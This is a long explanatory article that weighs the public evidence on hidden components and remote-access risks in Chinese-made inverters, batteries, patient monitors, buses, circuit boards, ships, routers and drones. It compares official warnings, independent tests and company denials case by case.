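The same Reuters article briefly described a real shutdown. In the longer copy reproduced in thinc.blog's *Did China Build “Kill Switches” into Solar Devices?* (2025), three people said that someone had disabled inverters in the United States and other countries "from China" the previous November. Reuters could not determine how many inverters had stopped or whether this had affected any grid, and the DOE declined to comment. Accounts from the time describe the shutdown as happening over an ordinary internet connection, though readers of an article about rogue devices could easily assume that those devices had made it possible.

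The inverters came from Deye, a company in Ningbo, according to Consumer Action Taskforce's *Deye*, a page on a consumer-rights wiki. Deye also makes inverters that Sol-Ark sells in the United States under the Sol-Ark name. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on a German IT blog that draws on the solar website solarboi.com, dates the shutdown to November 15, 2024. It also reports that Sol-Ark had held exclusive US sales rights since 2018. Other companies had still sold Deye-branded inverters for use in the country, and Sol-Ark had gone to court to enforce its rights. The disabled inverters displayed a message saying that their use was not allowed in Pakistan, the United States or the United Kingdom, and telling owners whom to contact.

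Deye gave a different reason. It told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that its contracts forbid distributors from selling inverters in the United States that are not certified to the safety standards of UL, an American testing organisation. The company said uncertified inverters could be dangerous, so it had built a check into them. EG4 Electronics (2024), a rival seller, said in a statement on November 19 that system messages had referred to exclusivity agreements, which suggests a commercial motive. Deye could have had both reasons, because the uncertified inverters were also the ones that competed with Sol-Ark's. A later version of Deye's *General Warranty Agreement* (2025) excludes hybrid inverters, which also manage a battery, if they are installed in the United States, Canada, Puerto Rico or Mexico.

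Sol-Ark denied responsibility, telling heise online that the inverters were not its products and that it had no control over Deye's actions. It complained that the on-screen message wrongly suggested it could service them. It also offered the affected households a possible solution, which according to BornCity was an equivalent inverter at a reduced price. Reuters later reported that the shutdown had led to a commercial dispute between the two companies, whereas BornCity says a dispute over sales rights caused the shutdown.

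No reliable count of the disabled inverters exists. Deye said that "a few inverters" had displayed the message, all in the United States, but BornCity cites reports from owners in Canada, Puerto Rico, Panama and Costa Rica. Its title also names the United Kingdom and Pakistan. Its evidence for those two countries is a photograph of the message, which lists places where the inverter is not allowed. Inverters in the United States would show the same list, so the photograph does not establish that any were disabled in the United Kingdom or Pakistan.

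"Displayed a message" also understates what happened to some customers. A German with a house in Costa Rica wrote in a comment under BornCity's post that the shutdown had left the house without power or running water for 16 days, until Deye supplied a code to unlock the inverter. The owner said the inverter was the European version. The comment is unverified, but it fits other reports from countries the message did not name, and it suggests that Deye's check sometimes flagged the wrong inverters.

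#### How the shutdown worked

Many owners connect their Deye inverters to the internet so they can monitor them through the company's cloud service. Deye says its inverters regularly check whether they are authorized and automatically display a warning if the check fails. It told heise online that it had "not remotely controlled or affected the devices in any way".

BornCity and the Consumer Action Taskforce page both report that the shutdown affected only inverters connected to the internet. If so, the inverters presumably received something from a server. Deye's denial would then be true only in the narrow sense that no employee had to send a command to each house. Somebody at Deye must still have decided which inverters would fail the check.

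Customers could have known about this connection, because Deye had previously asked owners in Germany to keep their inverters online so that it could diagnose faults remotely. BornCity had warned that the same access would let the company change settings or switch an inverter off.

Public's *China can cause blackouts in US* explains the shutdown differently, claiming that the Chinese had built remote-controlled cellular radios into the inverters. This appears to merge the shutdown with the separate Reuters claim about undocumented devices. It also fits the facts badly, because the inverters that kept working were the ones their owners had never connected to the internet, and a built-in cellular radio could have reached those too.

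The shutdown is still good evidence that a Chinese manufacturer can stop equipment in American homes, and that at least one was willing to do so over what looks like a sales dispute. It did not require a hidden part, and an owner could have prevented it by disconnecting the inverter from the internet, which would not work against a concealed cellular modem. Companies outside China have the same power. A leading European inverter manufacturer told PV Tech that "inverter companies could switch off the grid if they want to" (*‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe*, 2025).

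It is less clear whether Deye could also shut down the inverters it makes for Sol-Ark, which contain Deye hardware and software. None of them stopped in November 2024, and Sol-Ark says it manages them through its own platform and keeps the data in the United States. BornCity argued that Deye could bypass this platform, but it also published a correction from solarboi.com, which reported no indication that Deye could shut down Sol-Ark inverters.

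### The CATL batteries at Camp Lejeune

The utility Duke Energy leases land for a 13-megawatt solar farm at Camp Lejeune, a large Marine Corps base in North Carolina. It added an 11-megawatt battery system to the farm, using batteries from the Chinese manufacturer CATL (Contemporary Amperex Technology Company). The base's *Battery Energy Storage System Ribbon Cutting* described the system as the largest in the state.

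Duke Energy said on December 6, 2023, that it had disconnected the CATL batteries at Marine Corps base Camp Lejeune. Lawmakers and outside experts had raised concerns about CATL's links to China's ruling party (Martina, 2023, *Duke Energy disconnects CATL batteries from Marine Corps base Camp Lejeune*). The lawmakers wrote in a letter that a company supported by the party should have "no role or presence" on an American military site. They cited a report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a right-leaning think tank, that compared CATL to Huawei (Latitude Media, *Duke Energy disconnects CATL batteries in North Carolina*).

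Two months later, Duke told Reuters that it would decommission the batteries and also phase out CATL products at its civilian projects. In *Duke Energy to remove Chinese battery giant CATL from Marine Corps base*, Martina (2024) attributed the decision to pressure from Congress. Duke had installed the batteries less than a year earlier, according to WRAL's *Duke Energy to phase out Chinese batteries due to hacking concerns*. SupplyChainBrain reported that Duke planned the wider phase-out for 2027 and described it as voluntary and as support for a "robust American supply chain".

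The public case against the batteries was based on who had made them and their possible vulnerabilities, not on a hidden radio or any other component found inside them. The lawmakers' objection to CATL's presence on the base would have applied equally to a battery that could not communicate.

The undocumented radios that Reuters reported in batteries in 2025 were found from about August 2024 onwards, so they cannot have prompted the decision either. CATL appears in the Reuters article in a description of a Senate bill that would stop the Department of Homeland Security from buying batteries from six Chinese companies, including CATL and BYD. The article's two sources did not name any company as a maker of the batteries with the radios.

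CATL reacted angrily to the disconnection, according to etn.news' *US utility disconnects CATL batteries citing security concerns, sparking row*. Removing the batteries reduced the base's dependence on a supplier that Congress distrusted, which may have been reason enough, but the removal is not evidence of what they contained.

### Replies from China and the solar industry

Most manufacturers did not comment on the 2025 report. Huawei declined to comment, and the six battery companies named in the Senate bill did not respond to Reuters. Neither did Deye, although it had answered heise online's questions about the shutdown. Their silence is poor evidence of guilt, because Reuters' sources had not accused any particular company, and a company that denied having undocumented radios would mainly have drawn attention to itself.

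The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to what it called the "generalisation" of national security and accused the Americans of smearing China's infrastructure achievements. In the statement Reuters quoted, it did not address whether the devices existed. It responded similarly in mid-2026, when reports emerged that Washington was drafting a ban on foreign inverters. Ma (2026), in *US working on ban targeting Chinese energy inverters*, reported for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the embassy opposed the "overstretching" of national security and the suppression of Chinese companies.

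Western trade bodies took the Reuters report seriously, and some of them stood to gain from it. In a comment to PV Tech, Abigail Ross Hopper, then head of the Solar Energy Industries Association (SEIA), the main US trade body, called it "a serious issue" and, in the same sentence, a further reason for Congress to keep tax credits for domestic solar manufacturing. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members compete with Chinese producers, asked the European Commission to examine the risk of sabotage and espionage. Earlier that month, before the report came out, the council had called for limits on remote access by "high risk" Chinese manufacturers.

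SEIA's later position was more measured. Its February 2026 paper, *Inverter & Supply Chain Cybersecurity*, describes remote access as a normal way to maintain inverters and fix security holes, provided that owners manage it properly. It also says that attacks on solar and storage have been much rarer and less severe than attacks on other parts of the energy sector. The paper still asks for government support for American factories, but it also recommends measures that would help with undisclosed parts from any country, such as a right for buyers to inspect products and a bill of materials for both hardware and software.

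Florida Power & Light, the state's largest power supplier, was already trying to buy inverters from outside China, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, and other utilities were preparing for a ban. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made inverters for the US market, but it narrowed the restriction in August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (2026). Documenting every radio would not address the government's reasons for the restriction, which Baker McKenzie's *United States FCC adds inverters and robotics to Covered List* (2026) summarizes as the lack of a secure domestic supply and the remote connections now standard in inverters.

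## What other equipment has raised the same alarm?

Since January 2025, officials and companies have raised similar alarms about solar-powered roadside equipment in the United States, hospital patient monitors, electric buses in Norway and circuit boards meant for Denmark's energy network. In September 2026, unnamed American officials also accused the Chinese shipping company COSCO of hiding listening equipment on its ships. The evidence is best for the monitors and the buses, where investigators named the product and published their findings. In both cases, they found no hidden part, but they did find a remote connection that the manufacturer had documented or openly acknowledges.

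### Radios beside roads and railways

On August 20, 2025, the US Federal Highway Administration issued a security note about the inverters and batteries that power signs, traffic cameras, weather stations and vehicle chargers along American roads. The agency wrote that undocumented cellular radios had been found in "certain foreign-manufactured power inverters" and in battery management systems, according to the Reuters text in TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025). The agency was concerned that someone could use the radios to steal data or cause many outages at once.

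The agency did not identify a manufacturer or country, but the Chinese embassy in Washington responded by repeating its earlier complaint of a smear. The agency suggested that highway authorities list their inverters, scan them for unexpected radio signals, disable or remove any undocumented radios, and check that their networks were properly separated.

The note probably reported nothing new. The Department of Transportation, which oversees the highway agency, told Reuters that the note "summarises public and unclassified reporting", which could include Reuters' own article from May. But Reuters' source had mentioned cellular radios only in batteries, while the highway agency said they were in inverters too and cited state-level reports. Those reports may describe a separate find, or the agency may have repeated the original claim imprecisely. When Reuters asked the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure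 Security Agency (CISA), the main US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA referred it to the Department of Transportation, which referred further questions back to CISA.

The sources of a later railway warning are easier to trace. The Federal Railroad Administration wrote in its *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (2026) that a Department of Energy (DOE) report had "corroborated" news reports of unexplained communication devices in Chinese-made inverters and batteries. It cited the Reuters article of May 2025 as the news report, but the DOE report was a battery storage study from November 2024, six months earlier. The study could have described similar devices independently, but it could not have checked what Reuters' sources said.

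FRA's railway alert came out on January 29, 2026, and did not cite the DOE's more reassuring analysis of inverters, dated nine days earlier. The Reuters article, the highway note and the railway alert probably share some evidence and so are not three separate confirmations.

The railway agency asked railways to treat inverters and batteries as networked operational technology instead of "passive appliances", though compliance is voluntary. The advice is sensible even if nobody ever finds a hidden radio, because this equipment powers level crossings, hazard detectors and switch heaters on remote stretches of track where grid power is unavailable or expensive.

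### Contec patient monitors

The CMS8000, made by the Chinese company Contec Medical Systems, is a bedside monitor that tracks a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and other vital signs. Resellers also sell it under other names. On January 30, 2025, CISA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that its software contained a backdoor.

After an outside researcher reported a vulnerability and odd network traffic to CISA, the agency's team examined three versions of the firmware. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) reports that all three contained the same function. It switches on the monitor's network port, even if the port was off, and connects to a folder on a computer at a fixed internet address. If the folder holds a file with the right name, the monitor copies everything in the folder onto its own storage, overwriting existing programs. It does not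 check who made the files and keeps no record of what it replaced. Whoever controls the computer at that address could take over the monitor.

Public records showed that the address belonged to a university, not to Contec or any hospital. CISA judged it "very unlikely" that the function was a clumsy way to deliver updates, because a normal update system tracks versions and verifies files. It also noted that manufacturers usually direct their devices to a named server. A numerical address offers more deniability, since nobody has to register a name for it.

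CISA also found that the monitor sent patient data. Its team built a simulated network, created a fake patient, and attached a blood pressure cuff and other sensors. As soon as the monitor started up, it connected to the simulated address and began streaming the patient's data. In its analysis of the backdoor function, the team saw the monitor try to reach the university's real address but observed no communication with it.

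#### A backdoor or poor design?

Team82, the research group of the security company Claroty, bought a CMS8000, removed its memory chip and read the firmware. In *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, the group reported finding the same update routine but reached a different conclusion. Contec and several resellers had printed the suspicious address in their manuals and told hospitals to assign it to the central computer that collects data from all the monitors on a ward.

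This explains much of what CISA saw. Contec should have picked an address from the ranges reserved for private networks, but it picked one that belongs to somebody else on the public internet. If a hospital sets up its network as the manual describes, the monitor connects to the hospital's own computer. Otherwise, it may try to send the patient's data to whoever holds that public address.

Team82 could trigger the update routine only by pressing a button on the monitor while it was starting. NVD's *CVE-2025-0626* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a similar trigger, a user trying to update the device from its menu. To replace the software, a spy would have to get someone to the bedside or wait for the hospital to attempt an update. But the monitor streams data without anyone pressing a button, so this explanation is less reassuring about the data stream.

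The manuals show that Contec did not conceal the address. Claroty went slightly too far in writing that they demonstrate "a lack of malicious intent", because a company can disclose something and still have bad intentions. But a spy would have little reason to print the destination of stolen data in the manual, so bad design is the more likely explanation. The design is also dangerous, because a computer impersonating the address could take control of the monitor and fake a patient's vital signs, as Team82 showed at a conference in 2022.

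Whether the function is a backdoor depends on the definition. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) defines a backdoor as hidden functionality "that device users are not told about". The function fits that definition less well because the address appears in the manual. Under a broader definition that includes backdoors resulting from neglect, it qualifies because it overrides the hospital's own network settings.

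Contec responded mainly with patches. It sent CISA two trial versions in November and December 2024. The second left the network port off at start-up, but the suspect function turned it back on. In July 2025, the company released a patch that removes networking altogether, so only someone beside the patient can read the monitor.

CISA advised hospitals to take the monitors off their networks, and the FDA told patients who depend on remote monitoring to unplug the device and find another. The FDA knew of no injuries or security incidents connected with the flaws. It had authorized the monitors only for wired connections but knew that versions with Wi-Fi or cellular radios might be on sale. Those radios would be more like the crane modems than the monitors' software is, but CISA's published tests covered only firmware.

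In June 2025, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced "legal action", which was a subpoena to the Chinese medical device company Contec and its Miami reseller, Epsimed (The Capitolist, *James Uthmeier Subpoenas Chinese Medical Device Firm Over Security Concerns*). The Florida Attorney General's Office (2025) said there was evidence that Contec had concealed serious security problems, but a subpoena is a demand for information and does not establish that it did.

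### Yutong buses in Oslo

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, has more than 100 electric buses from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. In 2025 Ruter took a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL inside a mountain, where the rock would block outside signals, and had experts examine both.

The Yutong bus had a mobile connection through a Romanian SIM card, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. The manufacturer could use the connection to diagnose faults, update software and access the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The buses' cameras had no internet connection, and nobody could drive a bus remotely.

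The SIM card shows that the bus had a working connection to a mobile network, which has not been established for the crane modems. However, Ruter did not report that the connection was missing from the contract or the technical documents. Mobile connections for updates are common in new vehicles, and this one may have been disclosed.

The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air, so Ruter found it much less interesting. The Dutch bus was also three years older, which makes this a poor comparison between Chinese and European manufacturers. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* points out that newer European models, such as the Mercedes eIntouro, can receive updates over the air too.

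Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". It said that the unit handling the mobile connection had no physical link to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said that updates covered only comfort, display and diagnostic functions, and that the operator had to approve each one. This does not fully address Ruter's concern about the battery and power supply, because a bus without power will stop even if its manufacturer cannot control the brakes. Only a further test could show whether Yutong's system can cut the power, and Ruter did not report trying it.

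Movia, a Danish transport company, was more reassuring after Norwegian university advisers presented the findings at a conference. Movia said the findings showed that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus, according to Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). This agrees with Ruter if taking control means driving the bus. Movia also quoted the advisers as saying that this was "not a Chinese bus concern" and applied to any vehicle with similar electronics.

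Ruter kept its buses. All outside communication passes through one point on each bus, so Ruter's engineers could isolate the bus or delay incoming updates long enough to inspect them. The company began adding these protections, tightened its requirements for future purchases and informed the authorities. Its experts had also found weaknesses in a Chinese software update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider fixed them.

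Norway's transport ministry has since proposed guidance asking buyers to consider suppliers' security ties. It also proposed a possible security exemption from the rule that new buses must be emission-free, but it did not ban Chinese buses. The consultation was due to close on November 19, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*.

In Denmark, the consultancy EY reviewed the question for Movia, which announced in September 2026 that it had no documented reason to single out Chinese buses. EY gave Yutong full marks on software updates, but it based that rating only on questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus. Movia also had a financial reason to welcome the result, because it had estimated that choosing European buses in future tenders would cost 13 million to 26 million kroner more a year. Singapore's Land Transport Authority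 has ordered 100 electric buses from a Yutong consortium. The country's transport ministry said in January 2026 that manufacturers had assured it that existing electric public buses could not receive remote commands. It added that independent technical assessments were under way.

### Circuit boards in Denmark

On May 21, 2025, a week after the Reuters report on inverters, the trade association Green Power Denmark announced that imported circuit boards contained unexplained electronic components. The boards were about to go into equipment for Denmark's energy supply. doi.dk's *Electronics for the Danish energy sector contained mysterious parts* (2025) reported that an outside examiner had found the components before anyone connected the boards. Danish law did not require such an examination, but some companies pay for one on critical parts.

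Jørgen Christensen, the association's technical director, would not tell Reuters where the boards came from, what the components could do or who was investigating them. The public therefore does not know whether the boards were Chinese, or even whether the components could communicate. Christensen did suggest an innocent explanation, that the supplier might have designed the boards for several uses, only some of which needed the extra components. He still thought the components had no place in energy equipment.

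Green Power Denmark said that cooperation with the supplier was on hold and that it had informed the authorities. It did not name the supplier, and no manufacturer has replied publicly. In June, Green Power Denmark added that the components were unrelated to solar inverters and that it was asking suppliers why they were there, according to pv magazine. By then, the trade body SolarPower Europe had used the find to call for stricter cybersecurity rules for solar power. Reuters also mentioned the find in its September article on the American highway note, but left out the June clarification.

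Denmark's preparedness ministry would not confirm that there was an investigation, and the justice ministry, energy ministry and intelligence service did not answer Reuters. In June, three members of parliament cited press reports of the find in Folketinget's *Samrådsspørgsmål Æ* (2025), a formal question asking the energy minister whether controls on imported electronics were strict enough.

The minister replied on October 2 (Folketinget, 2025), explaining the rules but not identifying the components. Each energy company remains responsible for vetting what it buys, under a stricter law that parliament passed in February. The minister said that nobody could guarantee full security, even by banning parts from particular countries.

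The minister also gave figures that address a fear voiced in the Danish press, that a "kill switch" in one large plant could bring down the whole grid. Western Denmark's grid can withstand the sudden loss of at least 700 megawatts, while a typical large solar park produces about 100 and the country's largest about 238, so losing one park would not be enough. A fault that shut down eight typical parks at once could remove more than 700 megawatts, so a component used at many sites would be more worrying than one at a single site.

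### The allegation against COSCO

Two senior Trump administration officials told Reuters that COSCO, a large Chinese state-owned shipping company, uses concealed equipment on its ships to intercept military communications near the coasts of the United States and other countries. They said COSCO had worked with Chinese intelligence for decades. MarineLink published their account on September 1, 2026, in *US Says COSCO Collecting Intel with Concealed Equipment*.

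This allegation about intelligence equipment differs in kind from the discovery of modems in cranes. Those modems were in machines that someone else had bought, and nobody has established what they were for. COSCO's supposed equipment is on its own ships, so no buyer is being misled, and the accusation is entirely about what the equipment is for. It would also work differently from a modem, which gives outsiders a route into a machine. A listening receiver collects other people's signals and needs no connection to anything the ship controls.

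The officials insisted on anonymity and described the equipment only as "sophisticated" and distinct from routine communications hardware. They gave Reuters no evidence that an outsider could check. According to a 2025 US Naval War College report, China's military was probably using commercial and fishing ships to gather intelligence. That makes the officials' claim plausible, but it does not show that COSCO's ships carry concealed receivers.

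COSCO denied the claim in a statement covered by The Maritime Executive's *COSCO Calls Allegations of “Intelligence Collection” False and Unfounded*. It said that all the equipment on its ships served commercial purposes such as navigation and emergency response, and that none of it intercepted military communications. The Chinese embassy said that Beijing would never ask a company to collect intelligence abroad "against local laws". This denial is narrower than COSCO's, since a ship listening from international waters might not break any local law.

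On October 14, three senior House Republicans asked the Department of Homeland Security to remove COSCO's ships from Qualship 21, a Coast Guard programme that gives foreign ships with good safety records fewer routine inspections. At least 10 COSCO ships were enrolled in July. The Coast Guard's commandant ordered a review on October 15, according to Schuler (2026) in *Lawmakers Seek to Strip COSCO Ships of U.S. Port Inspection Privileges*.

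The lawmakers treated the spying as established, but their letter followed the Reuters story and should not count as a second source. One of them chairs the House Intelligence Committee and may have seen classified evidence. Yet they asked whether Coast Guard intelligence had received any warning about COSCO before the story was published, so they did not know everything the government knew.

### Ranking the evidence

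The table ranks these cases and the earlier ones by how much of the evidence outsiders can check, not by danger. Some fall between the main grades because a named organisation vouches for a find but withholds the product's name.

| Case | Public evidence | What was reported |
|---|---|---|
| Contec monitors | Named product, published tests | Unsafe connection to an outside address, probably through bad design |
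| Yutong buses | Named product, published test results | Mobile connection that could in theory disable a bus |
| ZPMC cranes | Named product, no published test of the modems | Modems missing from contracts, installer unknown |
| Inverters in the DOE's tests | Unnamed products, unpublished test by a named agency | Two of about 30 did not match their documents |
| Danish circuit boards | Unnamed product, no published test, named trade association | Components with no public explanation |
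| US roadside and railway equipment | Unnamed products, official warnings that draw on earlier reports | Undocumented radios or other communication devices |
| Reuters' 2025 report on inverters and batteries | Unnamed sources only | Undocumented communication devices |
| COSCO ships | Unnamed sources only | Concealed listening equipment, which COSCO denies |

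## Why are routers and drones suspected when no hidden part has been reported?

U.S. officials have distrusted TP-Link and DJI for years, although there appears to be no public report of an undisclosed component in a TP-Link router or a DJI drone. They object mainly to connections that the products openly have, and to the people who could decide what software runs on them. TP-Link Systems, which sells inexpensive Wi-Fi routers, has its headquarters in California but grew out of a Chinese company. DJI, based in Shenzhen, is the world's largest drone maker.

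### The nearest things to a hidden part

The closest TP-Link case to a hidden part is a software setting. Jahed Ahmed, who owned a TP-Link router, ran a Wi-Fi scanning app on a phone and found the router broadcasting two hidden networks that Ahmed had never switched on. The firmware had enabled them by default, according to CNX Software's *(Some) TP-Link routers enable hidden networks by default*. The networks could be a security risk, but they do not involve an extra part.

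For DJI, the closest thing to a report of a hidden part comes from OnDefend, an American security company that took apart two drone models with DJI's permission. OnDefend's *DJI Security Assessment* (2026) lists radio emissions missing from DJI's filings with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The testers traced the emissions to the circuits that generate the drones' ordinary control signal. The emissions changed in step with that signal, which suggests leakage rather than a second transmitter.

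OnDefend also advised DJI to remove antenna structures associated with a 4G dongle, a plug-in cellular modem, from drones sold in the United States. The antennas do nothing without a modem. DJI discloses the dongle option in its Matrice 4 manual (2025), which labels a "Cellular Dongle Compartment" in its diagram of the aircraft.

A spy would have little reason to hide a modem in a router or drone. An unexplained modem on a crane stands out because the crane can lift containers without one. A home router carries all of a household's internet traffic, so anyone who controls its firmware already has an internet connection. A drone's controller also goes online in normal use.

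### The investigations of TP-Link

In August 2024, the two leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called for an investigation of TP-Link in a letter to the Commerce Department. They cited the company's "unusual degree of vulnerabilities" and its duty to comply with Chinese law, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2025). They also said that its routers were on US military bases.

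By November 2025, more than half a dozen federal departments and agencies reportedly backed a Commerce Department proposal to ban future sales of the company's routers. Commerce officials had concluded that the routers handle sensitive American data and that the company remains subject to Chinese jurisdiction or influence. Both concerns could apply to a router with no undisclosed parts.

TP-Link disputes the second reason. It says it completed its split from the Chinese company TP-Link Technologies over about three years, manufactures in Vietnam, and develops everything except its chipsets in-house. But it told the Washington Post that it owns some engineering, design and manufacturing operations in China that used to belong to TP-Link Technologies. It says it runs them without Chinese government supervision.

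The argument therefore depends less on who owns the shares than on what those operations do. If engineers in China can alter the firmware, the Chinese authorities could pressure them regardless of the company's nationality. If the engineers have no access to it, the separation is a much stronger safeguard. Taking apart TP-Link's routers would not show whether they have that access.

The two sides also disagree about TP-Link's share of the American market for home and small-business routers, which Krebs on Security estimates at 50% and the company at around 30%. The share affects how many households a bad update could reach, but not how likely such an update is.

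In March 2026, the FCC stopped approving new foreign-made consumer routers of any brand unless the maker obtains an exemption. The government did not mention a hidden part in its reasons, which were published with the decision (FCC, 2026). It cited a news report about a criminal antitrust investigation of TP-Link, but only to support the statement that most routers in the United States come from abroad. An antitrust investigation concerns competition and would be unlikely to reveal what is inside a router.

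TP-Link still had no exemption in November 2026. It could sell its older models but not its new Wi-Fi 8 routers, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Trump Admin Still Won't Let TP-Link Sell Routers In US* (2026). TechSpot's *Asus routers escape US router ban, but TP-Link is still waiting* (2026) reports that TP-Link's Taiwanese competitor Asus has an exemption until March 2028. The government reviews applications in secret, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence distinguished the two companies.

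TP-Link has offered to invest $1 billion in American manufacturing and plans to assemble routers in Mississippi as early as 2027 (Neenan, 2026, *Router Maker TP-Link Proposing $1 Billion Investment in U.S. Manufacturing*). American assembly would make it harder for someone in a foreign factory to add a hidden part, but it would not determine who writes the firmware.

TP-Link also faces lawsuits. Florida accuses it of lying about its routers' security and its ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida sues TP-Link for ‘lying about the safety of its routers’*. The company says the lawsuits over its China ties are attempts to block its exemption.

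### What the hijacked routers show

Chinese state hackers have used TP-Link routers. In October 2024, Microsoft described a network of compromised TP-Link routers that several Chinese state-sponsored groups had used since 2021. The hackers exploited a flaw to run their own code on the routers, then used them for "password spraying", which means trying a few common passwords on a very large number of accounts. An employer would probably block a foreign server that made thousands of login attempts, but a few attempts from each of many home routers are much harder to notice. Using the routers also hides the hackers' location.

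In May 2023, the security company Check Point reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group it called Camaro Dragon had used a malicious firmware implant on TP-Link routers to attack European foreign affairs bodies. Check Point found the implant only on TP-Link devices but warned that the implant's components could work on other manufacturers' devices too.

These cases are evidence of danger to router owners, but they are weaker evidence against TP-Link itself, because Chinese groups have also exploited flaws in products from the American companies Cisco and Netgear. A hacker looking for routers to hijack needs a common, poorly secured model, and the maker's nationality matters little.

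The break-ins are weak evidence against the idea that TP-Link gives the Chinese state access to its routers, since hackers with the manufacturer's help would have less need to search for flaws. The evidence is weak because a government might save such access for a crisis or keep it from the groups that do its routine hacking.

The House letter's claim about an "unusual degree of vulnerabilities" would, if true, distinguish TP-Link from its competitors. Testing it would require comparing the number and severity of flaws across manufacturers, allowing for how many models each sells and how closely researchers examine them. Krebs on Security suggests that more expensive alternatives might be only marginally safer. Most consumer routers come with default settings that the owner needs to change, and a new router's firmware is often dangerously out of date before anyone opens the box.

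The government's case for the router ban has a similar weakness. The government argues that foreign-made routers were "directly implicated" in Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon, three Chinese hacking campaigns against American infrastructure and other targets. But it also says that most routers in American homes and businesses are made abroad. As with ZPMC's cranes, that alone could explain why most of the cases involve foreign-made equipment. In its published reasons, the government doesn't compare foreign-made routers with American-made ones.

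The wording also became stronger between the government's finding and the FCC's announcement. The finding warns of "potential built-in backdoors", but the announcement quotes the same passage as "a built-in backdoor", without "potential". Someone who read only the announcement could easily think officials had found one.

### What DJI drones send

A DJI drone collects images, flight data and locations, and sends them by radio to a controller. The flight app, which runs on the controller or on a phone, can then send data over the internet. The main security question is what data leaves the controller or phone, when it is sent, and who receives it.

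Kivu, a consultancy, examined four consumer models of DJI drone in 2018 and found that they did not upload photographs, video or flight logs unless the user chose to. They did not record sound or use facial recognition. When users uploaded flight logs, however, the app sent some access credentials encoded but not encrypted. *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (sUAS News, 2026), a critical review of the audits that DJI publicizes, notes that a law firm hired Kivu on DJI's behalf.

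Researchers not hired by DJI found other problems. River Loop Security's *Security Questions Regarding the Recent DJI Go 4 App* (2021) describes a software component that logged a significant amount of information about users' devices. DJI appears to have removed it after several security companies published their findings. Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI* reports security flaws in all four models its researchers tested. These findings are reasons to distrust DJI's software engineering, but none of the problems required a hidden part.

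OnDefend's audit examined the hardware most thoroughly. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the company tested two Air 3S consumer drones and two Matrice 4E professional drones. It bought the consumer drones without telling DJI and took the professional ones from a dealer's existing stock, which made it harder for DJI to supply specially prepared units. The testers compared the parts on the circuit boards with the expected bill of materials, scanned for radio signals and recorded the controllers' internet traffic. They reported no unauthorized hardware changes, unexplained transmissions or serious vulnerabilities, but listed 10 low-risk weaknesses.

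DJI offers a Local Data Mode that is meant to stop the flight app from using the internet. In OnDefend's tests, it kept user data from leaving the app, but the controller's operating system and other apps could still connect. An operator who wants complete isolation also has to turn off the controller's network connection. All the connections went to addresses in the United States, some of them on content delivery networks associated with the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. An address indicates only where a server appears to be, not who can read the data there or where they send it next.

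sUAS News criticizes DJI for presenting narrow tests as a general guarantee. Some of the "audits and certifications" on DJI's website cover only a cloud service, and three are for a robot vacuum cleaner. The criticism is mostly fair, but it goes too far in one place. DJI once said that data from its Government Edition, a locked-down version for federal users, could never be shared by accident, and sUAS News claims that OnDefend's traffic results disprove this. OnDefend tested ordinary drones, so its results cannot settle what the Government Edition does. sUAS News also accepts that the documents do not show DJI stealing data or building in a backdoor.

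### A missing review and a court case

Congress's defence law for fiscal year 2025 gave the government until December 23, 2025, to decide whether DJI was safe. Unless a national security agency cleared the company by then, the FCC had to add its equipment to the Covered List, which would block approval of new models. DJI asked for the review, but it never took place, according to Digital Camera World's *The US never conducted its promised security review of DJI*. DJI commissioned OnDefend's audit as the deadline approached.

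The FCC added DJI's equipment to its list on December 22, along with foreign-made drones in general. An executive-branch body had found the risk unacceptable. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the finding did not name DJI. It covered the company by referring to the equipment described in the law. The listing is therefore poor evidence that officials had found something new in a DJI drone. DJI's failure to obtain clearance is also poor evidence of this, because no agency carried out the review that could have cleared the company.

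DJI is also fighting its Pentagon designation as a "Chinese military company". The Pentagon listed it in October 2022, DJI sued two years later, and a district judge ruled for the government in 2025. On August 14, 2026, an appeals court sent the case back. *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the court rejected three of DJI's four arguments, including its claim that it had been denied due process.

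DJI won on the fourth. The court found "no publicly stated rationale" for the government's belief that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, and said the district judge could examine the classified record. DJI called the ruling a step toward "correcting an unjustified designation", according to Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026). DJI remains on the list in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*.

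The original ruling and the appeal were about whether DJI supports China's defence industry. A win for either side would not show whether DJI's drones leak data or have security flaws.

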